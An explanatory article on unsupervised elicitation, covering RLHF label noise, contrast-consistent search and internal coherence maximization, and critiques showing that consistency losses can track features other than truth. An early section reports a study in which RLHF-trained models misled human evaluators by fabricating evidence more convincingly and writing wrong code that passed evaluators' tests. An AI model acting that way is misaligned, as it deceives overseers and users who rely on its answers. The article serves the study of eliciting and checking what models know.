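# Unsupervised elicitation: training labels from a language model's own consistency judgments

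## Why one might want training labels without people

Unsupervised elicitation trains a language model on labels that no person supplied. A label is a short verdict on an example, such as "this solution is correct" or "the first reply is more helpful." Normally people write the labels and developers train the model on them. In unsupervised elicitation, a procedure searches for labels that fit together well according to the model's own probabilities or internal states, and training uses those. The two main methods are contrast-consistent search (CCS), from 2022, and internal coherence maximization (ICM), from 2025.

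### From text predictor to assistant

An AI assistant starts as a pretrained model, or base model, which its developers have trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. It can continue almost any document, but this training doesn't teach it to answer questions helpfully. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors.

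The contractors began by writing good answers to prompts. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts with such answers; fine-tuning means adjusting the weights of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and each ranking broke down into preference pairs: this answer over that one. From these comparisons, on about 33,000 prompts, the team trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For each pair, training minimised

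$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $x$ the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference between two rewards is thus the log odds that a labeler would choose the first answer over the second.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model answered fresh prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained on demonstrations. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

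All of this depends on the contractors' judgment. Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which they considered quite high for so complex a task. They also say that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to human values at large.

### When the labels are wrong

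Some of the disagreement among annotators is probably noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a collection of human ratings of model outputs, raters gave identical content scores ranging across the entire scale. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped the preferences participants had just expressed between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Preferences are a shaky basis for training if the people who expressed them don't notice when they are changed. Still, random noise is the milder problem, since much of it averages out with enough labels.

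Averaging annotators' judgments doesn't help when none of them can judge the task. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, point to physics questions that have objective answers but are so specialised that PhD students and PhD holders get as many as 40% of them wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagine a future assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code, and ask who could tell whether it is safe to run. Reinforcement learning makes judging errors worse than they would be in a static dataset, because it favours any answer that scores well, even if only because the judge is mistaken.

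*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) documents a case in which training raised human approval but barely changed correctness. Models went through RLHF on two tasks with checkable answers, questions about long passages and programming problems. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. After training, their approval rate rose by 9.4 percentage points on the questions (with a reward model trained on general chat preferences) and by 14.3 points on the programs. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before and 70.2% after. The model made up evidence both before and after training, but did so more convincingly after. Its incorrect programs became harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote but failed most of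 the benchmark's tests.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR Blogposts article by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, found faults in the original paper's training code that weaken its case. The code had cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, 86 to 88% of the examples no longer held enough information to determine the answer, and the reward model never saw the story at all. When they repaired these faults, switched to a newer model and let it reason in writing before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of falling as reward rose. The fall did not return when they put the truncation back and kept the other changes, so the original effect also depended on the older model or on the absence of written reasoning. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study, and they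 do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original team told them that limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators also have limited information.

The remaining evidence supports a narrower claim than the title. A judge that could not check the facts rewarded plausible arguments, and the model, which mostly could not have found the right answers either, learned to produce such arguments. This illustrates the danger of training on verdicts from someone who cannot judge, but labels from the model itself would help most in a different case, where a model could have found the right answer and instead learned to argue for a wrong one.

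### Eliciting a concept and teaching one

The alternative assumes that pretraining has already taught the model the relevant concepts, and that later training only has to bring them out. Burns and colleagues argued that a model that can write complicated code should also represent whether the code does what the user asked, so a supervisor need only "elicit what the strong model already knows". The ICM paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), has the same first author as the study of misled evaluators and extends the claim to mathematical correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness.

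Training can teach a model something its weights do not yet contain, such as last week's news or one reader's taste in poems, or it can elicit an ability the model already has by showing which task is wanted. A model can have a concept and still fail to apply it. Wen and colleagues found that Llama base models, from Meta, were only 48% accurate, about chance, when simply asked whether a solution to a grade-school maths problem was correct. Fine-tuning on 2,560 correctly labelled solutions raised the 8-billion-parameter model to 78%. So few examples probably didn't teach it arithmetic. More plausibly, they showed it what the task was, in which case much of the labelling people do specifies a task rather than teaching a skill. The same explanation fits InstructGPT, which sometimes followed instructions in other languages although more than 96% of its training prompts were in English.

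The premise doesn't help with concepts the model lacks. It may also hold better today than later, as Burns and colleagues warned, because pretraining text is full of people answering questions at a human level. Human-level concepts may therefore be easy to draw out, while knowledge beyond the human level, which no document demonstrates, could be harder to draw out.

### Four statements and no answer key

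An example from the ICM paper shows how a model can produce labels without anyone supplying them. The task is to mark each of four statements true or false: (1) lying is more harmless than honesty, (2) honesty is more harmless than lying, (3) hacking unit tests (getting code past its automated checks by a trick) is more harmless than writing correct code, and (4) writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

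Four statements can be marked true or false in sixteen ways. Each statement has a mirror image, and exactly one of the two can be true, so only four of the markings are logically consistent. Two of these are mixed, with one rating honesty and test-hacking as better and the other rating lying and correct code as better. No single idea of harmlessness connects the two judgments in a mixed marking, so a model that sees one has little reason to expect the other. The remaining two markings are coherent, with one rating honesty and correct code as better and the other rating lying and hacked tests as better. Mutual predictability, the ease with which the model can infer each label from the rest, is higher for these two.

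The model chooses between the markings based on the word "harmless". It assigns a higher probability to the marking in which honesty and correct code are the harmless options. The choice therefore depends on the wording of the statements and what the model learned about that wording in pretraining. People are still involved, because someone wrote the statements, picked the word and imposed the rule about mirror images. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter post on the same work by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, notes that the method gives limited control over how the resulting model behaves, so people still need to supply a task description or a constitution (a written list of principles).

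### Where to look for consistency

Evidence of this kind can come from two places inside a language model. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests methods that use each.

The first is the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing a text. A researcher writes the same question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and records the activations for both halves of this contrast pair. A probe, a small and usually linear classifier, then uses the activations to predict whether each answer is correct. CCS trains its probe without labels, by training it to give opposite and confident answers to the two halves.

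The other place is the output, the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token. Researchers usually work with the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities. A probability of 0.9 has a log-probability of about −0.1, a probability of 0.5 about −0.7, and one of 0.01 about −4.6. Adding log-probabilities corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so a sum can score a whole set of labels at once, which is how ICM uses them. For a single question, the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" gives a simple truth score.

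### How researchers compare labels

Golden labels are a benchmark's reference answers, which researchers treat as correct, though people or models may have helped produce them. For the maths solutions, Wen and colleagues checked the final answers and had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, validate the intermediate steps. For Alpaca, a dataset of paired chatbot replies, their golden test label is the majority vote of four people. Human labels are the unprocessed judgments of paid annotators, and the Alpaca training set has one person's judgment per pair. Model-made labels come from a language model. In unsupervised elicitation, this is the same model that will be trained on them. In other cases it may be a different, more heavily trained model. For example, one comparison in the ICM paper uses GPT-4o, which votes ten times on each example.

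There are two ways to use labels. One is to put them in the prompt as solved examples, from which the model infers the task without any change to its weights. Few-shot prompting uses a handful of examples, many-shot prompting uses a hundred or so (160 for Alpaca), and zero-shot prompting uses none. The other way is to fine-tune the model on the labels, which changes its weights, so the effect persists without examples in the prompt.

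Accuracy is the share of test items on which the model's verdict matches the golden label. A useless method can have high accuracy when most items share the same label. If 99 of 100 computer scripts are safe, a detector that calls every script safe is 99% accurate but misses the unsafe one. AUROC avoids this problem by measuring the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The detector that gives every script the same score gets 0.5.

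### Two rival answers to the same problem

Easy-to-hard generalization trains a model on easy questions, where people's labels are trustworthy, in the hope that it will also improve on hard ones. Hase and colleagues found that this usually recovered 70 to 100% of the improvement that labelled hard data would have brought. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked questions by how well thousands of models had answered them, instead of by human measures such as school grade. They found that the improvement carried over only to a limited extent and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, until training sometimes made the model worse.

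Weak-to-strong generalization trains a strong model on a weaker model's labels, to simulate people supervising systems more capable than they are. Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model and, on language tasks, typically recovered about half of the performance gap between that model and a fully supervised GPT-4. Adding a training term that favours confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%, but they recovered far less on reward modelling, which assistants depend on. A more recent refinement, *Trust Functions* (2026), trains a predictor of which weak labels are correct and gives the strong model only those.

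Easy-to-hard and weak-to-strong generalization both use some labels from outside the model, and these labels indicate the intended concept even when they cover only easy cases or contain errors. Unsupervised elicitation, which Wen and colleagues describe as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak supervision, can identify the concept only from the wording of the task and the model's own consistency.

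## Contrast-consistent search: a true/false direction from yes/no pairs

The simplest consistency rule is that the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as answers to the same question should add up to one, because exactly one of them is right. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, relies on little more than this rule. It searches a model's activations for a direction, meaning a weighted sum of the activations, that takes high values on true statements and low values on false ones. The search ignores the model's own answers because a model trained to imitate people or to please raters may output a falsehood even though its activations still encode the truth. CCS leaves the model's weights unchanged and produces a small probe, whose outputs can serve as labels.

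### From a question to a pair of activations

The contrast pair for the question "Are cats mammals?" consists of a text ending in "Yes", called $x^+$, and a text ending in "No", called $x^-$. Any two mutually exclusive answers work, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review, or "choice 1" and "choice 2" for a multiple-choice question. The model processes each text separately, and the researcher records one layer's activations at the last token (the final layer, in most of the original experiments). This gives two lists of numbers, $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$.

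These two lists differ for two reasons: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one text is true and the other false. A probe could exploit the wrong difference. If it simply detected the word "Yes", it would give every $x^+$ a probability near one and every $x^-$ a probability near zero, which is perfectly consistent and confident but amounts to answering "yes" to every question. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract from each half its own average over the dataset:

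$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = \phi(x^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = \phi(x^-) - \mu^-.$$

Subtracting $\mu^+$ removes whatever the word "Yes" adds to the representation of every text that ends with it. This leaves the differences between each text and the others with the same ending.

Subtracting the averages shrinks the gap between true and false for most questions when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose truth adds 1 along some direction and falsehood subtracts 1. If "yes" is right half the time, both averages are zero along that direction, so subtracting them changes nothing. If "yes" is right nine times in ten, the "Yes" half averages +0.8 and the "No" half −0.8, so the subtraction moves the two halves of a question whose answer is "yes" from +1 and −1 to +0.2 and −0.2. Angsten and Hays (2023) pointed out in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent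 Search* that Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in all their datasets, and reported that the method performs worse without balancing. Balancing a dataset also requires the correct answers, which someone who needs the method wouldn't have.

### The probe and its two losses

The probe multiplies the activations by a list of weights $\theta$, adds an offset $b$, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

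$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b).$$

Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to minimise, on average over all the pairs,

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2.$$

The consistency term on the left is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The confidence term on the right is zero when at least one of them is zero.

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
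|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe could get a perfect score by outputting 0.5 for everything if the loss had no confidence term, or by calling every statement false if it had no consistency term. With both terms, a probe that ignores its input does best by always outputting 0.4, which gives a loss of 0.2, so a loss near 0.2 means that the probe has found nothing. Burns and colleagues trained ten probes from random starting points and kept the one with the lowest loss, so choosing the probe required no labels either.

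To answer a new question, the probe averages its two estimates that the answer is "yes":

$$\tilde p = \tfrac12\big[p(x^+) + (1 - p(x^-))\big].$$

With outputs of 0.8 and 0.3, the average of 0.8 and 1 − 0.3 is 0.75, so the answer is "yes". *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) simplified the rule. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when $\theta^\top(\tilde\phi(x^+) - \tilde\phi(x^-)) > 0$, so the offset $b$ cancels, and so does everything the two halves have in common. The probe only has to identify which half of a pair lies further along the direction, without putting all true statements on one side of a boundary and all false ones on the other.

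The outputs of a probe trained with contrast-consistent search make poor probabilities. Fry and colleagues trained two probes on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, using a question-answering model called UnifiedQA. One probe used the model's encoder (the part that processes the input) and the other used its decoder (the part that writes the answer). The encoder probe gave much more confident outputs but was right 52% of the time, while the decoder probe was right 98% of the time.

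### Which end means "true"

The pairs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same total loss in the table because swapping the two probabilities changes neither term. A probe that gets every question right can therefore have the same loss as one that gets every question wrong, and training may end at either. CCS sorts the questions into two groups but doesn't determine which group's answer is "yes".

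Burns and colleagues used the test answers to compute accuracy twice, once with each end of the direction taken as "true", and reported the higher figure. Fry and colleagues did the same. Under this rule a probe that is right on 30% of the questions counts as 70% accurate, and nothing can score below 50%. Coin flips on 400 questions would average only about 52%. Untrained probes gain far more, because almost any direction in the activations correlates somewhat with the answer, and the rule counts positive and negative correlations alike. Random directions averaged 64% over Fry and colleagues' five datasets and four sets of activations, and reached 81% on product reviews with the model DeBERTa. The baseline for a CCS probe is therefore nearer 64% than 50%, and a result in the high fifties may be no better than a random direction's.

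The rule also slightly favors the probe over ordinary prompting, because a prompted model's "yes" already has a fixed meaning. In practice, a dozen or so trusted answers would usually be enough to determine which side of a reasonably accurate probe means "true".

The true group can also be identified without labels. If the probe puts statements A and B in different groups, one is true and the other false, so "A and B" must be false and "A or B" must be true. The group containing "A and B" is then the false one. Burns and colleagues proposed this in an appendix but didn't use it for their main results. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky et al., 2023) used it to make CCS fully unsupervised. The method works only if the model represents truth the same way in compound statements as in simple ones.

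### What the 2022 experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested six models. RoBERTa and DeBERTa only encode text, T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have an encoder and a decoder, and GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, predicts the next token, as today's assistants do. The ten datasets covered the sentiment of reviews, the topics of articles, story endings, everyday physical reasoning, questions about passages, and whether one sentence implies another. The team used 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from one small one), with about nine prompt wordings per dataset. They trained on 60% of the examples without labels and tested on the rest.

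For comparison, they prompted each model directly for its answer. Models often lean towards one answer regardless of the question, so they also shifted the threshold to split the answers evenly, which raised average zero-shot accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. As a ceiling, they trained the same kind of probe with labels. They left T0 out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

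| Model | Adjusted zero-shot | CCS | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The average gain of four points comes mostly from T5. Over the other four models, it is just under two points. CCS also fell well short of the labelled probe, which means that the activations held a good deal of usable information that the search missed. But CCS accuracy varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 6.1 for zero-shot accuracy.

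Two further checks suggest that CCS doesn't simply recover the model's answer from its activations. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, as good as training on each dataset separately, so it had not just picked up a quirk of one question format. The second check used a version of DeBERTa with no training on sentence-pair tasks and put the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the prompt, where the model's output at the final token carries little information about the sentiment. On the product reviews, direct prompting got 71.6% and CCS got 93.7%.

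In the experiment closest to the paper's motive, the team tried to get the model to imitate falsehoods by putting a short list of questions with absurd answers before the actual question. One answer, for example, was that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

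This is weaker evidence than it looks. The team reports a similar effect when they put correct answers in the list, so the prefix may have confused the model by being out of place, without tempting it to say false things. CCS accuracy also held up only on the encoder's activations. On the decoder's, which are closer to the output, it dropped from 81.0% to 73.5%. The team did not test a model that had learned to deceive, because they knew of no suitable set-up at the time.

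GPT-J's 61.7% was worrying because modern assistants are also next-token predictors. On GPT-Neo, another such model, Fry and colleagues got 55.1% from CCS and 56.0% from random directions. Not all next-token predictors show this weakness. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) probed a middle layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and reached 99% or 100% on simple factual statements, such as which country a city is in, and 93% on product reviews. They reached only 54% on whether one sentence implies another, and on several datasets the result depended heavily on the random starting point.

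### Replacing the loss with a principal component

Burns and colleagues also tried a method that needs no probe training. For each question, they subtracted the "no" text's activations from the "yes" text's, after removing the averages. This cancels what the two texts share and ideally leaves only their difference in truth. The result points towards "true" when the answer is "yes" and the opposite way when it is "no", so the differences across a dataset should spread out along one line. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the differences spread the most. The method projects each difference onto that direction and takes the sign of the result as the answer, though which sign means "yes" is still undetermined.

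This variant averaged 69.2%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. A related variant, which looks for the direction that splits the differences into two tight clusters, averaged 69.8%.

Scott Emmons, an AI safety researcher, argued from these figures in 2023 that CCS owes its accuracy more to the contrast pairs than to its loss. The two simpler methods reach 97% and 98% of the accuracy of CCS, and he concluded that standard methods can easily find the useful direction once a researcher has built the pairs and subtracted the averages. These percentages understate the gap, since a coin flip would already reach 70% of the accuracy of CCS. Counting only accuracy above 50%, the simpler methods keep 91% and 93%, which still supports his argument.

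His other evidence is algebraic. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of the two halves of a pair along some direction. Because the averages are zero after the subtraction, the spread that principal component analysis maximises is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = \mathbb{E}[X^2] + \mathbb{E}[Y^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[XY].$$

The squares are large when the positions are far from zero, so they reward confidence, much like the confidence term. The product term adds to the total when $X$ and $Y$ have opposite signs, so it rewards consistency, much like the consistency term. The simpler method thus rewards the same two properties with a different formula, which explains why the accuracies are close. The comparison shows that the CCS loss can be replaced, but not that confidence and consistency are unnecessary, because the replacement rewards both.

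Emmons also suggested that the small remaining advantage of CCS might come from its offset $b$, which the simpler methods lack. The simplification by Fry and colleagues makes this unlikely. The offset cancels when the probe is used to answer a question, so it could help only by changing the direction that training finds.

### Testing the claim about the pairs

Fry and colleagues set out to find what CCS is really optimising. They measured two things along each candidate direction: $\sigma_d^2$, the average squared distance between the two halves of a pair, and $\sigma_m^2$, the average squared size of their sum, which is small when the halves lie at equal distances on opposite sides of zero. They then minimised

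$$\lambda\,\sigma_m^2 - (1-\lambda)\,\sigma_d^2$$

for different values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$ this is the principal-component method. At values above 0.9 it finds directions close to those of CCS, with an average cosine similarity of 0.63, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular ones. CCS probes from different random starts had an average similarity of 0.78 with one another. CCS, then, is mostly a search for directions along which the halves of each pair balance, with a weaker preference for keeping them far apart.

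The accuracies, averaged over the same datasets and activations as before, support Emmons. CCS got 71.1%, the principal component 73.1%, and the new objective 75.6% with the most accurate $\lambda$. The team used labels to choose $\lambda$, so the last figure isn't an unsupervised result, but the principal component has nothing to tune. Its direction had a similarity of only 0.17 to that of CCS, yet it did at least as well. Fry and colleagues concluded that the method succeeds because of the pairs and that the exact loss is inessential. The random directions fit this conclusion too, since they reach 64% with no objective, about two thirds of the way from guessing to CCS.

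Averages hide cases where the choice of objective matters a great deal. On UnifiedQA's decoder, CCS got 83.1% and the principal component 75.3%. On T0, which the original averages leave out, the figures were 77.6% and 58.9%. Schouten and Bloem found a sharper split with Llama-2. When they took the activations at the answer itself, the principal component came within one point of the median CCS run on seven of nine datasets, though on two of these both methods were near chance. When they took them at the full stop after the answer, it fell to about chance on three of those datasets, while CCS stayed above 90%:

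| Dataset | CCS (median of 30 runs) | Top principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of numbers | 92% | 56% |
| Cities and countries | 98% | 51% |
| Product reviews | 93% | 53% |

The second principal component still separated true from false in the pair differences for the cities and the reviews, and the fourth did so for the comparisons, each with an accuracy above 90%. Something else varied more at the full stop, so a method that always takes the direction of greatest variance found that instead.

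Schouten and Bloem also trained probes on each half of the CCS loss alone, using a symmetrical form of the confidence term that treats "both true" and "both false" alike. On five datasets where CCS works well, probes trained on confidence alone scored between 81% and 100%, close to the full loss on most of them, while those trained on consistency alone scored between 60% and 70%. This is surprising because the confidence term was supposed only to stop the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. They also tried to prevent that solution by forcing the weights to a fixed length and removing directions in which the data didn't vary, but the consistency term did no better.

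Their explanation is that a direction can satisfy the consistency term without carrying any information, because if all the activations lie close to zero along it, the two halves of every pair also add up to nearly zero. The confidence term steers the probe towards directions with a large spread, where balance between the halves is informative. They proposed measuring the balance relative to the spread, which turns the search into an eigenvalue problem with an exact solution and no random starting point. The new method matched CCS almost exactly wherever CCS was reliable, and on the other datasets it mostly fell between the worst and best CCS runs.

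Emmons's claim holds up well in a narrower form. Removing the averages from the contrast pairs makes truth one of the most prominent features left in the activations, and for many datasets any sensible objective will then find it. Where another feature is more prominent, the balance between the halves helps to pick out the right direction, as it did at the full stop, unless that feature also flips between the halves as truth does. In COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, the two possible answers often differ in how pleasant they are, and the strongest direction Schouten and Bloem found there tracked pleasantness. The second strongest tracked truth, with an accuracy of 70%.

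## Why consistency under negation does not single out truth

Pleasantness in COPA is one example of a feature other than truth that is consistent under negation. Burns and colleagues had argued that a language model would have few such features, and their case for CCS depended on this claim. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss cannot distinguish truth from any other way of sorting questions into two groups. In their experiments, CCS found some of those other groupings.

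### A perfect probe for any feature

Take any rule $h$ that assigns each question either 1 or 0, such as "1 if the question has an even number of letters". Define a probe that gives the "yes" text the value of the rule and the "no" text the opposite value:

$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q).$$

For a question with an even number of letters, the outputs are 1 and 0. They sum to one, so the consistency term is zero, and the smaller output is zero, so the confidence term is zero too. For all other questions the outputs are 0 and 1, with the same result. The total loss is zero, and no probe can do better. The probe's answer to a question is

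$$\tfrac12\big[h(q) + (1 - (1 - h(q)))\big] = h(q),$$

so it answers "yes" to exactly those questions that have an even number of letters. A probe that is always right is just the special case in which $h$ is the answer key.

The team's second theorem covers real probes, which never output exactly 0 or 1 and so never reach zero loss. Given any trained probe and any target rule $g$, we can construct a new probe that keeps both outputs where the original answer matches $g$ and replaces each output with one minus itself where it doesn't. Outputs of 0.8 and 0.3, which mean "yes", become 0.2 and 0.7, which mean "no". The consistency term stays the same, because $(1 - a - b)^2 = (a + b - 1)^2$ for original outputs $a$ and $b$.

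The original confidence term does change, from $0.3^2$ to $0.2^2$ in this example, because it rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this lopsidedness and replaced the term with

$$\min\{a,\; b,\; 1-a,\; 1-b\}^2,$$

which is $0.2^2$ both before and after the swap. With this correction, any probe that tracks truth has a counterpart with exactly the same loss for every other way of sorting the questions.

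The theorems show only that such probes exist as mathematical functions, a limit that Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. A CCS probe can only compute a weighted sum of activations, so if the activations contain no direction for the number of letters, training will never find the even-letters probe. The theorems therefore imply that a low loss is no evidence that a probe has found truth, but experiments are needed to determine what training finds.

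### Words and opinions that displaced the answer

Farquhar and colleagues tested Chinchilla, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL. Chinchilla is a next-token predictor with 70 billion parameters, T5-11B was used in the original CCS experiments, and T5-FLAN-XXL is a version of T5-11B fine-tuned to follow instructions. The researchers compared CCS with the principal-component method and with k-means, which sorts the pair differences into two clusters. For each setting, they trained 50 CCS probes from different random starting points and reported all of them, not only the one with the lowest loss.

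**Irrelevant words.** The team randomly added "Banana" to the end of half of the film review prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. With ordinary prompts, all the methods classified the sentiment of the reviews well on Chinchilla. With the added words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. The principal component and k-means separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts instead, and many of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. Sentiment still appeared in the activations as a weaker split within each of the two word groups.

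The result is puzzling because the added word is the same in both halves of a pair, and whatever the halves share should cancel. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, offer an explanation. Language models appear to represent combinations of features along directions of their own, including "exactly one of these two features is present". Suppose one such direction takes these values:

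| Added word | Half ending in "positive" | Half ending in "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | +1 | −1 |
| Shed | −1 | +1 |

Each column averages zero, so subtracting the averages changes nothing. The two values in every pair have equal size and opposite signs, which is the pattern CCS searches for. The direction behaves as truth would, except that its sign depends on the word.

The effect also appeared on BoolQ, but on DBpedia, where the task is to choose a text's topic, the correct answer stayed more prominent than the word. The simpler methods still found the answer there, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. The word affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than the other two models, though some of its CCS probes still found the word.

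**A stated opinion.** The team then ran a more realistic test than adding "Banana" to the end of a film review. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her verdict on the review, a verdict the team had chosen at random. The unsupervised methods on Chinchilla predicted Alice's verdict accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. The CCS probes agreed with one another much more than they had in the "Banana" test. One mention of Alice's opinion was enough to make the methods predict it on Chinchilla and T5-11B, but T5-FLAN-XXL needed several, so the team used five.

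These probes may not represent what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only detect whether the word in her verdict matches the word at the end of the prompt, which would be the same kind of combination as in the banana table. Either way, the probes don't detect the review's sentiment.

In the third experiment, Alice's opinion was only implied, because she gave no verdict on the text being classified. The prompt showed her identifying the topics of earlier texts, correctly except when the topic was a company. It included the explanation that she avoided that answer because she disliked capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on the company texts but did well on the rest, so they had not simply failed to learn the task. The principal component and k-means still gave the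 right answer, as did the probes on T5-FLAN-XXL. On T5-11B, the probes had mostly learned whether a text was about a company, whether or not the prompt included Alice's dislike of capitalism.

The last change was to the wording of the prompt and introduced no rival feature. The plain prompt asked whether a given answer to a question from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was true. A second version added instructions to read each question literally and avoid myths, and a third attributed those instructions to a Professor Smith. Accuracy on Chinchilla was poor with the plain prompt and better with the other two, especially for the principal component and k-means. The other models showed less systematic differences, and T5-11B was mostly at chance.

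Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge wouldn't depend on such details. The wording of the prompt seems to have changed mainly how prominent the true/false direction was, rather than what the model worked out. Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B, using a different set of claims because they found many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous. A probe trained on labels got 81% with all three prompts, so the information was equally available each time. But the principal component rose from 66% with the plain prompt to 79% with either of the others, and CCS rose from 66% to 76% with the professor prompt.

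### Negations and popular beliefs

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had already found that CCS can pick out the wrong feature without any planted distraction. They built contrast pairs from simple factual sentences and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and trained probes on the base model LLaMA 30b. The loss was very low, between 0.003 and 0.013 depending on the layer, but accuracy was only 50 to 57%. In the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for those with one. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", even though they had normalised the activations as Burns and colleagues prescribed.

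The probes behind these figures had a hidden layer of 100 units. Such a probe can use differences that remain after the averages are removed, such as how widely the two sets of activations spread, which a linear probe would find much harder. Levinstein and Herrmann say the other variants they tried gave similar results, so the hidden layer may not be the cause. In one of the language model's layers, the probe reached a low loss without tracking either negation or truth.

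They also make a philosophical argument that coherence can't isolate truth. For any sentence $x$ and any property $P$, such as being commonly believed, the laws of probability guarantee that

$$\Pr(x \wedge P(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)) = 1.$$

The property "true and commonly believed" satisfies the same sum rule as "true". Checking all the other laws of probability rules out some properties but leaves many.

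This equation proves less about CCS than it seems to, because a CCS probe applies the same test to both halves of a pair. "Antarctica is the largest desert" is true, but most people don't believe it, so it fails the test "true and commonly believed". Its negation also fails, because it is false. A probe using this test would output 0 for both halves and incur a high loss. Levinstein and Herrmann's other example, "believed by most people", avoids this problem. Most people would reject the sentence about Antarctica and accept its negation, so the probe would output 0 and 1, which gives zero loss but the wrong answer.

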